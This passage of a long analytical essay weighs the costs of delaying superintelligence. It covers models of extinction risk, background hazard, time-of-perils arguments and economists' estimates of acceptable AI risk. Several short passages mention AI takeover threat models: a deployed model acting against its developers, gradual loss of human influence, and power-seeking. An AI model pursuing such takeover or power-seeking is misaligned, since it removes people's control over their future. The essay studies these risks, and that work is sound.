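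The same formula applies to launching superintelligence. Suppose the launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and waiting doesn't lower that risk. In the 20% of cases where everyone dies, a year's delay gives them one more year at the present level, v₀. In the other 80%, assuming a fixed end date, it replaces a year at the late level, v₁, with another year at the present level. The expected loss from the delay is 0.8 × v₁ − v₀, which is zero when late years are 1.25 times as valuable as present ones. If they are less valuable than that, the delay is worthwhile even without a safety benefit. If v₁ is 1,000 and v₀ is 1, the expected loss is 799.

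This loss doesn't depend on how much progress superintelligence would bring at once. Whether it brings a decade's worth of inventions or a millennium's, launching it a year later moves everything that follows back by one year. That setback might also be temporary. If the rest of civilisation eventually caught up with the path it would have followed, the loss would be the length of the delay, D, multiplied by the difference between the value of a year today and the value of a year at the point of catching up. Suppose a year is worth 1 today and would be worth 3 in 2100, and a ten-year delay had no effect after that date. The loss would be (3 − 1) × 10, or 20, even if later years were worth 1,000 each.

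### If progress levels off

Christiano (2013), in *How useful is “Progress”?*, argued that faster progress only gets humanity to the same destination sooner. He expects the quality of life to reach a plateau, because material progress has to stop long before civilisation does. Arithmetic supports this, since an economy that grew by 1% a year for 10,000 years would become about 10⁴³ times larger, and the affectable universe contains at most 10²³ stars. Reaching the plateau a little earlier would not improve the lives of later generations living on it. If the world of 1900 had appeared in 1800, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but the same things would then have happened a century sooner.

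Ord argues that an extra year on the plateau could be worth an enormous amount, especially if civilisation had spread to billions of billions of worlds by then. Christiano is right that the level people eventually reach stays the same, but if the end date is fixed, arriving a year sooner gives them one more year to enjoy it. The plateau supports Bostrom's case for putting safety ahead of speed, since a year's delay removes one year of it and extinction removes all of it. But speed would be worthless or harmful only if the end date moved as well. Ord also thinks humanity might not survive long enough to reach a plateau.

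If there is no plateau, the share lost to a year's delay depends on how the curve rises. Ord mentions several possible shapes. Settlers moving outwards at a constant speed would occupy a volume that grows with the cube of time. The height of the curve would grow in the same way if every settled place provided a steady flow of value, but only with the square of time if each place held a fixed stock of resources that the settlers used up on arrival. Steady exponential growth is another possibility. The table shows what these shapes imply if the future has a fixed end a billion years away.

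| How value grows | Share lost to a one-year delay | Risk reduction that pays for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Early rise to a plateau | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Settlement, with a fixed stock in each place | about 1 in 330 million | about 1 in 33 million |
| Settlement, with a steady flow from each place | 1 in 250 million | 1 in 25 million |
| Exponential growth of 2% a year until the end | about 1 in 50 | about 18 percentage points |

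If the end is 16.5 billion years away, the fixed-stock case gives a loss of one part in 5.5 billion, the same as Ord's physical figure. The steady-flow case gives about one part in four billion, so counting wasted starlight at its full value makes little difference.

Exponential growth is the exception. If value grows by 2% a year, a one-year delay reduces the value of every later year by about 2%, no matter how long the future lasts. Delay then matters a great deal even to someone who applies no discount rate. Ord doubts that value can keep growing exponentially for so long, and the physical limits behind Christiano's plateau are a strong reason to agree with him. A century of rapid growth after superintelligence arrives would not have this effect if growth then slowed, because nearly all the value would still lie in the long period afterwards.

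### Choosing which kinds of progress to delay

Even if humanity lasts only a million years, most of them on a plateau, bringing all progress forward by a year is worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by one part in a million. Ord thinks the improvement in survival would be far easier to achieve, since putting all of civilisation a year ahead might take about a year's work from everyone alive. He concludes that work to speed up progress can compete with work to reduce existential risk only if it does more than make the same progress happen sooner, such as making an existential catastrophe less likely or improving humanity's values before they become permanently fixed.

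He therefore favours some kinds of progress over others. He suggests that defensive technologies and greater collective wisdom could make humanity safer, and that moral progress could give later generations better values to act on. He mentions the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought the basic danger was that technological power was growing faster than wisdom. Christiano also thinks the balance between different kinds of progress matters more than the overall speed.

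Forethought points out that if speeding up everything at once would be bad, but speeding up moral and institutional progress would be good, then speeding up the remaining kinds of progress must be even worse than speeding up everything. Ord accepts that this might be a reason to delay some technological, economic and scientific progress. Progress of these kinds made nuclear weapons, climate change and the large-scale depletion of resources possible.

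A slowdown in AI is a change of this sort if other work continues. The launch risk in the example falls only because people keep working on safety during the delay. If a pause stopped that work too, the risk would still be 20% when the pause ended. So anyone proposing a delay has to explain what work will continue during it.

The separation may be hard to achieve. Amodei argues that researchers would have learned little from a pause in 2023, which implies that some safety work needs more capable models. Slowing AI could also slow medicine, or the defensive technologies that Ord wants to encourage. On the total view, these side effects matter mainly if they change the chance of survival or the quality of the long future, because the delay itself removes so little value. If a slowdown cut launch risk by one percentage point but set back defences against engineered pandemics, raising that risk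 by two points, it would make survival less likely overall.

Ord's comparison is also between reaching a better future sooner and reaching it later, and he notes that it does not weaken the case against stagnation. If the end date is fixed, a year at today's level is worth 1, and late years are worth 1,000, a one-year delay loses 999 in total, while staying at today's level permanently would lose 999 in each of those late years.

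## Extinction risks during the wait and after it

During each year of delay, the expansion of space puts about one part in five billion of the future out of humanity's reach, but a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could take away all of it. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the expected loss from it over a year's wait is five million times the loss from expansion. On the total view, then, the best reason to hurry may be that humanity could die out during the wait in a disaster that a superintelligence would have prevented.

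### When to launch if waiting is also dangerous

Binder's timing model, from 2021, sets this danger against launch risk. Let h be the background hazard, meaning the chance per year of a catastrophe from the dangers that a successful launch would end. Let p₀ be the launch risk today, and suppose safety work reduces it continuously at a rate r. If humanity launches after t years, its chance of reaching a good future is

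e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

This multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance of surviving the launch. In the recurring example, p₀ is 20% and r is 0.105, so the risk falls by a tenth each year (e^(−0.105) is 0.9).

Suppose the launch risk has fallen to p. Another year of waiting lowers it by about rp. The same year brings a chance h of catastrophe, which makes a difference only in the 1 − p of cases where the launch would have gone well. Waiting stops being worthwhile when rp equals h(1 − p), so the best time to launch is when

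p = h ÷ (h + r)

The starting risk does not appear in this formula and affects only how long humanity takes to reach the right level. With h at 0.1% a year, that level is 0.94%, and a risk that starts at 20% falls to that level in 29 years, or 38 years if it starts at 50%. After the 29-year wait, humanity has a 96% chance of a good future, compared with 80% if it launches at once. If the only loss from waiting were the galaxies moving out of reach, the best wait would be 175 years, but with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, waiting that long would reduce the chance of a good future to 84%.

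| Yearly loss from waiting | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Chance of a good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 billion (expansion of space only) | 175 years | about 1 in 500 million | almost 100% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 93 years | about 1 in 90,000 | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% | 96% |
| 0.23% | 21 years | 2.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 8 years | 8.7% | 84% |
| 2.6% or more | none | 20% | 80% or less if humanity waits |

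Nobody knows which row is right. Natural disasters set a low floor on the risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the chance of natural causes driving humanity extinct is below one in 870,000 a year. Even a rate at that limit would cut the best wait from 175 years to 93.

Estimates that include human-made dangers are far higher and much less reliable. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad mentions a 2008 Oxford conference whose participants gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100, or 0.23% a year if spread evenly. But that estimate covers every cause of extinction, including superintelligence, so using it for h counts the danger from superintelligence twice, once during the wait and again at the launch. The danger from weaker AI does belong in h. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential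 Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that AI systems could conceivably cause human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence. A slowdown that allowed such systems to keep spreading might raise the background hazard.

If h never falls below some fixed level, humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the launch is, because waiting for ever makes extinction certain and any chance of survival is better. This conclusion depends on the hazard lasting for ever, and a civilisation with centuries to spare might find other ways to reduce it.

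Binder was more worried about launchers who care mainly about their own survival. A government that fears nuclear attack might put its own hazard at 1% a year when humanity's is 0.1%. It would launch after eight years, when the launch risk had fallen to 8.7%, although humanity would do best to wait until that risk was below 1%. If researchers published a technique that halved today's launch risk to 10%, the government would still launch at 8.7%, but after 16 months. The total risk would fall in this example, because the launch would be no more dangerous and the wait would be shorter. Binder warned that sharing safety techniques could increase the total risk by bringing launches forward, but this would happen only if someone more patient would otherwise have launched first.

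### State risk and step risk

Binder's two dangers fit a distinction Bostrom drew in 2014. State risk builds up with time spent in a dangerous condition, such as living in a world with nuclear weapons. Step risk comes from making a transition, however long it takes. Gan (2026) models how to pace AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and explains that a slowdown spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. A pause stops step risk while it lasts, but state risk continues.

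Other technologies also involve a choice between enduring a danger and taking a risk to escape it. For example, releasing particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet might permanently reduce the danger from climate change, but a botched attempt could itself be catastrophic.

People who favour delay sometimes forget about state risk. A forum post, *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, criticises the assumption that society would stay the same if technology did. The post still accepts that people can reasonably disagree about whether to speed up, slow down or stop, because every option carries some risk.

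### When faster growth makes survival likelier

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply this distinction to technology as a whole. They conclude in the December 2025 version that the growth rate that minimises existential risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, the total hazard is the sum of the annual hazard at each level multiplied by the years spent there. Suppose humanity must spend 50 years at an annual hazard of 0.1% and 50 years at 0.3% before it reaches safety. The total is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.20), or about 82%. If technology advances twice as fast, each stage lasts 25 years, the total halves, and the chance of survival rises to about 90%. People living through the acceleration would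 see the hazard triple 25 years earlier, and might well conclude that growth was making them less safe.

If technology instead stagnates at a level with any hazard at all, catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower than it is now, but humanity would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably end in disaster.

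This argument gives no reason to expect safety at the end. If the hazard never falls towards zero, humanity is doomed at any speed. Their reason for optimism is that rich societies buy more safety. They suppose that people keep a share x of what technology would allow them to consume and give up the rest to reduce risk, either by spending it on things like pandemic detection or by banning dangerous products. The hazard is then

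k × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology and k, α and β are constants. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people keep their old standard of living, x halves, so the hazard changes by a factor of 2 × ¼ and ends up half as large. When people are poor, consumption matters too much to them for this to be worthwhile, and the hazard rises with technology. Later, an extra purchase adds little to their lives and they have more to lose, so they sacrifice more and the hazard falls. Economists call a rise followed by a fall of this kind a Kuznets curve, and some have found the same pattern in pollution.

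The fall is fast enough to make long-term survival possible only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is greater than 1. If γ is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if γ is 1.5, as in the simulation, it is worth 35% as much. The simulation's figure is a central estimate in macroeconomics, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says the idea that societies put safety further ahead of growth as they get richer seems consistent with the data. But people may be less willing to pay for protection against extinction than for clean air, because everyone who pays for that protection shares the benefit with the whole world and with later generations.

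Trammell and Aschenbrenner start their simulation in 1949 and set the constants so that the hazard is 0.1% today and peaks in about 25 years. The chance of surviving from now on in their simulation is about 65%. Jumping ahead ten years in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, and standing still for ten years at today's hazard would lower it by a similar amount. In the recurring example, ten years of safety work reduces launch risk by 13 points, so even on their figures a ten-year delay is easily worthwhile if it makes superintelligence that much safer.

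### Where the growth argument fails

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result applies when all the technologies that affect risk speed up together. They give a counterexample in which dangerous technology accelerates but protection improves on a fixed schedule. Suppose the hazard at time t is A × x, where A is the level of dangerous technology and x falls as 1 ÷ (1 + t)² as protection improves. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the hazard adds up to 2 over all time, and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving for ever. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and the chance is zero.

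Safety work on AI may resemble this counterexample. In the recurring example, launch risk falls by a tenth each calendar year, so reaching superintelligence sooner means launching it with less protection. The objection no longer applies if more capable AI would speed up safety research to the same degree.

Policy also has to respond well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who balances consumption against safety for the whole world, and they accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result. Competition might cause such a failure. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms race to build AGI if the market is large enough, even when achieving it has negative expected value. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that the Kuznets curve requires humans to stay in charge. If AI with fixed values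 takes over before anyone has recognised the danger from growth, perhaps nobody will act on it.

Step risk, which comes from inventing things rather than having them, weakens the case for speed further. Suppose doubling the speed of progress multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ. Doubling the speed also halves the period of danger, so the total hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference. If ζ is 1.5, because experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, doubling the speed raises the total by 41%. Good policy can offset this where one precaution covers many experiments. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against every virology laboratory at once, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

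When both kinds of risk are present, there can be a best pace. Suppose that at today's pace state risk will add 0.05 to the total risk and step risk 0.20, and that the yearly step hazard rises with the square of the pace. At half the pace, state risk doubles to 0.10 and step risk halves to 0.10, so the total falls from 0.25 to 0.20. At a quarter of the pace, the total is 0.25 again. If the two starting figures were swapped, doubling the pace would be best. Stopping entirely is never best in this calculation, because state risk would then accumulate forever.

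2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives on the December 2025 version, reads the paper as a general case against slowing down, arguing that people escape risk by advancing quickly and not by waiting. It says slower progress is safer only under extremely narrow conditions. But it quotes a passage in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth increases step risk whenever the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. That could easily be true of AI, since developers who rush have less time to study each system before they build the next. The 2024 version also says that its argument is not a case against regulating risky technologies, because heavier regulation is one of the main ways growth makes people safer.

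### If the danger never ends

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result matters to the total view because they expect the hazard to fall in the end. Thorstad asks what reducing existential risk is worth if it doesn't. He supposes that every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of getting through the next i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

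v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four times as much as one century.

Now suppose somebody removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later risks. The chance of survival rises by f × r. Surviving means having this century and everything expected after it, which is worth v + v(1 − r) ÷ r, or simply v ÷ r. The gain is therefore

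f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. At 20%, the reduction is ten times larger in percentage points, but the future it protects is a tenth as long. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth no more than v.

If the risk of extinction is a constant 20% a century, humanity can expect to survive about 500 years, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth five years of delay instead of Bostrom's 10 million. Thorstad points out that the more dangerous people think every century is, the less each percentage point is worth, although people who think extinction is likely usually see its likelihood as a reason to prioritize preventing it.

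Later centuries could be far better than this one, with many more people in them, so Thorstad lets the value of a century grow in proportion to time, and then with the square of time. At 20% extinction risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v in the first case and 4.5v in the second. Growth adds so little because humanity would probably go extinct before most of it happened. The chance of surviving 100 centuries at that risk is about one in five billion. If the risk is only 0.02% per century, the same cut is worth 500v in the first case and five million v in the second.

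Reducing the risk in later centuries as well adds little value unless the reduction is enormous. At a starting risk of 20% per century, cutting the risk by 10% in every century forever is worth five-ninths of v, and even a 90% cut is worth only 45v.

### The time of perils

The most important assumption is that the risk stays the same. Carl Sagan suggested that many civilisations gain the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it, and that those that survive this "time of perils" become safe. If humanity is in such a period, surviving this century brings it closer to a very long future, and the stakes are again astronomical.

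How much they return depends on how long the danger lasts and how safe humanity is afterwards. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for N centuries, including this one, and s a century from then on. (Here s is a risk, not the value of an AI future.) Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − 0.2)^N] + f × 0.2 × (1 − 0.2)^(N−1) × v(1 − s) ÷ s

The long expression on the right is the value of reaching safety, weighted by the chance of reaching it. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

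| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.01% | Later risk 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 200v | 20,000v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 82v | 8,200v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 3v | 290v |

With no safe period, the same cut is worth 0.1v. Lowering the risk to 1% a century would be a great achievement, but humanity's expected future would still be only about 10,000 years. The stakes are astronomical only if the danger ends fairly soon and the risk then stays tiny.

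Thorstad thinks there is little support for this hypothesis. According to a *Summary* of his paper, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for it, but objects that Aschenbrenner's original model made consumption the source of the danger, when new technology is a more plausible source of the worst risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this criticism. In that model, new technology raises the hazard if people go on consuming the same share of what it makes possible, but the hazard falls if they keep only their old standard of living and put the rest into safety. The newer model therefore answers the objection only in part. The fall also requires β to be greater than α, meaning that the extra safety spending removes more danger than the technology adds. Trammell and Aschenbrenner impose this condition because without it humanity could survive only by reducing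 its consumption to nothing. This is a reason not to model the other case, but it is not evidence that the condition holds.

Space settlement might also reduce extinction risk. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, disagrees with Thorstad about this, but agrees that dealing with risks one at a time will not be enough and that humanity needs some larger change. Distant settlements would protect against an asteroid or a pandemic on Earth, but less so against a hostile AI, which could travel to them.

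The stakes can be large even if Thorstad's doubts are reasonable because, as with uncertain discount rates, the hopeful possibility dominates the average. If there is a 1% chance that the danger lasts one century and the risk afterward is one in a million per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth at least 200v. To bring that value down to the value of a single century, Thorstad would need to show that the chance of this hopeful possibility is below about one in 20,000. A lack of good arguments for a hypothesis doesn't justify that much confidence against it, but it is fair to ask why such a small chance should decide the matter.

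### Could aligned AI end the danger?

AI is the most direct candidate for the change Rendall has in mind. *ARCHES* suggests that safe AI could automate a wide range of measures against other catastrophes. A superintelligence might detect new diseases early, help prevent nuclear war and stop hostile AI systems before they became dangerous. If it also created no new dangers, launching it would end the time of perils in a single step.

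The risk has to stay very low for millions of years, though, and success at launch does not guarantee that. Gan counts the danger from a deployed model as state risk, because the longer the model operates, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes a slower failure in which people gradually lose their influence to AI and never get it back. AI systems would have to stay aligned through every later change, including changes they make to themselves.

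Thorstad also questions whether AI is as dangerous as the hypothesis usually assumes. Many people expect advanced AI to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replies that usefulness is not enough. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for danger works only if AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. As evidence against this, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. The logical point is good, but the test is weak, because a chatbot's answers in conversation may not predict how a more capable system would act with real power.

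If he is right about AI, the best wait is shorter. With a background hazard of 0.1%, the best wait is 16 years if the launch risk starts at 5%, and seven months if it starts at 1%.

A launch that reduced the background hazard without ending it would change Binder's answer less than one might expect. Let M be the expected value of the future after a successful launch, divided by its expected value if nobody ever launches. The launch risk at which to stop waiting becomes

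[h ÷ (h + r)] × (1 − 1 ÷ M)

Suppose a year of life is equally good with or without superintelligence. If a successful launch cuts the hazard from 0.1% a year to 0.01%, the future is ten times longer on average, M is 10 and the best wait is 30 years instead of 29. If it only halves the hazard, M is 2 and the best wait is 36 years. If it leaves the hazard unchanged, M is 1 and the best choice is never to launch, because launching adds a risk with no benefit to offset it. But if superintelligence left the hazard unchanged and made each year a hundred times better, M would be 100 and the best wait would again be 29 years.

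## What delay and extinction cost people now alive

On a person-affecting view, extinction and delay matter only for what existing people would lose. Pre-2026 estimates of these two losses vary widely, largely because they rest on different assumptions about whether anyone now alive will see the benefits of advanced AI.

### Extinction as billions of early deaths

Bostrom took up this view in the last part of his 2003 paper. He argued that it gives almost no weight to future people, because any policy that affects the future also changes who is conceived, so most of the people born under one policy would never have existed under another. If nobody now alive will last long enough to use much of the universe's resources, extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, or 240 billion years of life in total. Bostrom regarded this as a huge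 disaster, but on a similar scale to poverty, hunger and disease. A person-affecting utilitarian would treat extinction risk as very important but not as the overriding priority, and might do more good by working on another problem.

The estimate that people now alive have an average of 40 years left still looks right. Life expectancy at birth is about 74, and the United Nations age groups in Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026) imply an average age of about 34. In an extinction, the 8.3 billion people now alive would lose about 330 billion years of life.

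Gregory Lewis estimated in 2018 the cost of saving some of those years. He assumed a population of 7.6 billion with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so that extinction would take an average of 32.5 years from each person and 247 billion years in all. He put the risk of extinction at 1% over the century, spread evenly. He imagined a project that costs $1 billion a year and lowers that risk from 1% to 0.99%, an effect he took from a study of biological threats. Each year of the project would save about 330,000 years of life in expectation. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Lewis estimated that saving a year of life would cost between $1,500 and $26,000, with a mean of $9,200.

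Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 years gives only about $3,000 per year saved. The mean is probably higher because it averages the cost per year across many possible inputs, and that cost is very high whenever the project saves few years. The $3,000 figure is arguably the better guide for someone deciding whether to fund the project, since it compares the price with the expected number of years saved.

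Even at $9,200, Lewis thought the project a better buy than extra healthcare in rich countries, though a worse one than the best global health programmes. He was arguing against the idea that extinction risk matters only to people who hold the total view. His result depends heavily on the 1% risk. If the risk were 10% a century, the same proportional cut would cost a tenth as much per year of life. If only people alive today count, preventing a catastrophe in 2090 is also worth much less than preventing one next year, because most of them will have died by then.

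In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) uses American prices to calculate that people would each pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% chance of death. This implies a value of $10 million for a whole life, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, about 27 times Lewis's mean cost. If AI poses a 1% risk over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. For comparison, Jones puts the cost of the Covid response at 4% of GDP in slides from November 2025.

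Spending money on safety makes people somewhat poorer, but if AI is delayed, some people who would otherwise have lived to benefit from it could die before it arrives.

### A chance of living to see the benefits

Bostrom thought people now alive might live far beyond a normal lifespan. Machine intelligence could transform technology within their lifetimes, or molecular machines could halt ageing. He considered it unwise to put the chance of such a breakthrough below 1%, because people have such a poor record of forecasting technology. Even a 1% chance could greatly increase expected lifespan, since he imagined people living for perhaps billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds. A 1% chance of a billion years is worth 10 million years in expectation, compared with the 40 years that people would ordinarily have left.

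This assumes that extra resources and extra years remain valuable. Bostrom had some doubts about resources, since Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But advanced technology might turn resources into longer lives or greater mental powers, and he saw no clear reason why those would quickly lose value.

If they don't, extinction is far worse for people now alive than the loss of 40 years suggests. Dying of old age shortly before the breakthrough is worse too, because it costs a person the same enormous future. Let V be the value of that future to someone who reaches it, m the share of people who die each year, p the launch risk today and g the amount by which a year of safety work lowers it. If V is so large that the year spent waiting hardly counts in itself, the wait is worthwhile when

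(1 − m) × (1 − p + g) × V > (1 − p) × V

V cancels out, just as the number of future lives did in Bostrom's argument about the supercluster. The comparison then depends only on the yearly death rate and the yearly gain in safety, which could easily be of similar size. Bostrom concluded that someone with a person-affecting view has to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, but he gave no figures for this balance.

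### A year's deaths as extinction risk

About 62.4 million people died in 2024, according to Statistics Times, out of a population of 8.16 billion. That is roughly 170,000 deaths a day, or 0.76% of the population in a year. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) puts the 2025 total at 63 million. Both sources use the 2024 edition of the UN's population data, which is still the latest. The estimates in Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) end in 2023, so the figures for later years are projections, including a death rate of 0.77% for 2026. The next update is expected in July 2027.

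If AI would have prevented every one of those deaths, a year's delay costs the lives of 0.76% of the population. A 0.76% chance of extinction kills the same number of people on average. A year's delay therefore has a break-even risk reduction of about 0.76 percentage points, some 38 million times the figure implied by Ord's estimate of the galaxies lost. (It is lower if the launch itself is dangerous. With a launch risk of 20%, AI would have saved those people in only 80% of cases, and 0.61 points is enough.)

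The 0.76-point figure is an upper bound. AI could not prevent every death from the day of its launch, since new treatments need testing, manufacturing and distribution, and some people would still die in accidents. If AI prevented a tenth of deaths in its first years, launching it a year later would lead to about 6.2 million more deaths over that period, equivalent to 0.076 points of extinction risk. The figure also falls if the people saved are old and gain little time. Suppose AI prevented every death but the people it saved lived only ten more years on average, while extinction took 40 years from everyone. Measured in years of life, a year's delay would then be equivalent to 0.19 points of extinction risk.

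A slow start makes less difference if AI eventually prevents nearly all deaths. Suppose it prevents a tenth of them for ten years and all of them after that. Launching a year later would mean about six million more deaths in the first year and, because the complete cures would also arrive a year late, about 56 million more a decade later. The total is again about a year's deaths.

In the example of a 20% launch risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about ten years if AI prevents all deaths and gives survivors a very long future. By then the launch risk is about 7%. The wait is still ten years if AI prevents only a tenth of deaths in its first decade and complete cures come afterwards, because the best wait depends on people's chance of living until those cures arrive. If AI never prevents more than a tenth of deaths, the best wait is about 32 years.

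These waits are probably too long, because they assume that the death rate will stay at 0.76% a year. Births keep the world's death rate low by adding young people, but the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. If they have an average of 40 years left, the equivalent constant death rate is 2.5% a year. Bostrom's 2026 model also assumes an average of 40 years left, and it usually gives best waits of under ten years.

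Delay also harms some populations more than others. In INED's *All countries*, the French demographic institute's table of UN projections, 11.4 of every 1,000 Europeans are projected to die in 2026, compared with 6.8 in Latin America and the Caribbean, mainly because Europeans are older. If AI prevented every death, a year's delay would cause as many expected deaths among Europeans as a 1.14-percentage-point increase in extinction risk. For people in Latin America and the Caribbean, the equivalent increase would be 0.68 points.

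### How much extinction risk is higher income worth?

AI could also make people much richer, which a count of deaths does not measure. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk would be worth taking for higher income, and then for longer life as well. The *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024.

In his simplest model, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that makes consumption per person grow at a rate g but carries a yearly extinction risk δ. When the planner switches it off, the growth and the danger both stop, and the survivors keep the standard of living they have reached. If today's consumption is 1, running the AI for T years raises it to e^(gT) and gives humanity a survival chance of e^(−δT). The planner chooses T to maximise

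e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT))

where u is the utility, or wellbeing, that people get from a given level of consumption. Jones treats all the growth and all the risk as happening at once. As a result, the number of people and the discount rate drop out, and the answer is the same whether or not future generations count.

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by g and brings a chance δ of losing everything. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The planner should stop when the two sides balance:

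δ × v = g

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. Jones supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the long-run American rate, with a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is then 10, so the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. v eventually reaches 10 because richer people have more to lose by dying and less use for extra income.

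How soon it comes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, where γ is 1, v rises by only 1 each time consumption becomes 2.7 times larger. Raising v from 6 to 10 takes a 55-fold increase in consumption, which takes 40 years. The planner therefore accepts a 33% chance of extinction over those 40 years.

If γ is 2, an extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Once consumption has risen by just 57%, a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. The planner's best choice is then to run the AI for 4.5 years and accept a 4% risk of extinction. If γ is 3, the best choice is 2.4 years, with a 2% risk.

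Jones made up the 1% yearly risk. Nobody knows the real figure, and the answer is extremely sensitive to it. Doubling the risk to 2% lowers the ratio of g to δ to 5. That is below 6, so even a planner with logarithmic utility never switches the AI on, rather than running it for 40 years of rapid growth.

People would also disagree about the right choice even if they knew the risk. With γ at 2, someone at the average American level of consumption would start the AI if the yearly risk were below about 1.7%. The limit is 4% for someone who consumes half as much and about 0.8% for someone who consumes twice as much. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Jones suggests that poorer countries might therefore accept more danger from AI than rich ones. He also worries that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate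 more risk than the average person.

The simple model overstates the case for running AI because it assumes the economy stops growing when the AI is off. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), an online extension of Jones's paper, allows 2% growth without AI. With utility very close to logarithmic, this cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15 and the extinction risk the planner accepts from about 31% to 14%.

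### Why longer life justifies more risk

Jones's richer model includes ordinary growth of 2% a year and replaces the yearly extinction risk with a single risk at launch. The planner either launches the AI permanently or never launches it. Without AI, people die at a constant rate of 1% a year and so live for an average of 100 years. Jones considers an AI that halves this death rate, raising the average lifespan to 200 years, and another that immediately makes everyone infinitely rich. The table gives the highest extinction risk at which launching is better than never launching.

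| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income | Infinite income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk far more than infinite income does, because the utility people get from consumption has an upper limit. With γ at 2, Jones's utility function is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so infinite income raises it by at most a sixth. A one-in-seven risk of extinction would cancel that gain even if incomes never grew without AI. Ordinary growth will provide some of the gain anyway, so the acceptable risk is only 7.1%.

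Additional years of life have no such ceiling. Someone with a comfortable home gains little from a second one, but a great deal from another 50 years in the first. Jones adds a discount of 1% a year to the 1% death rate, so a life at a steady standard of living is worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years. Risking 50 years to get 67 breaks even when the chance of death is 25%. Longer life therefore accounts for most of the 29% in the table, and higher income adds only about four points.

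The discount reduces the value of those extra years. If only people now alive count and they care equally about every year of their lives, halving the death rate doubles what they have to gain. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, the acceptable risk is then about 52%, compared with 3.5% if AI only raises income.

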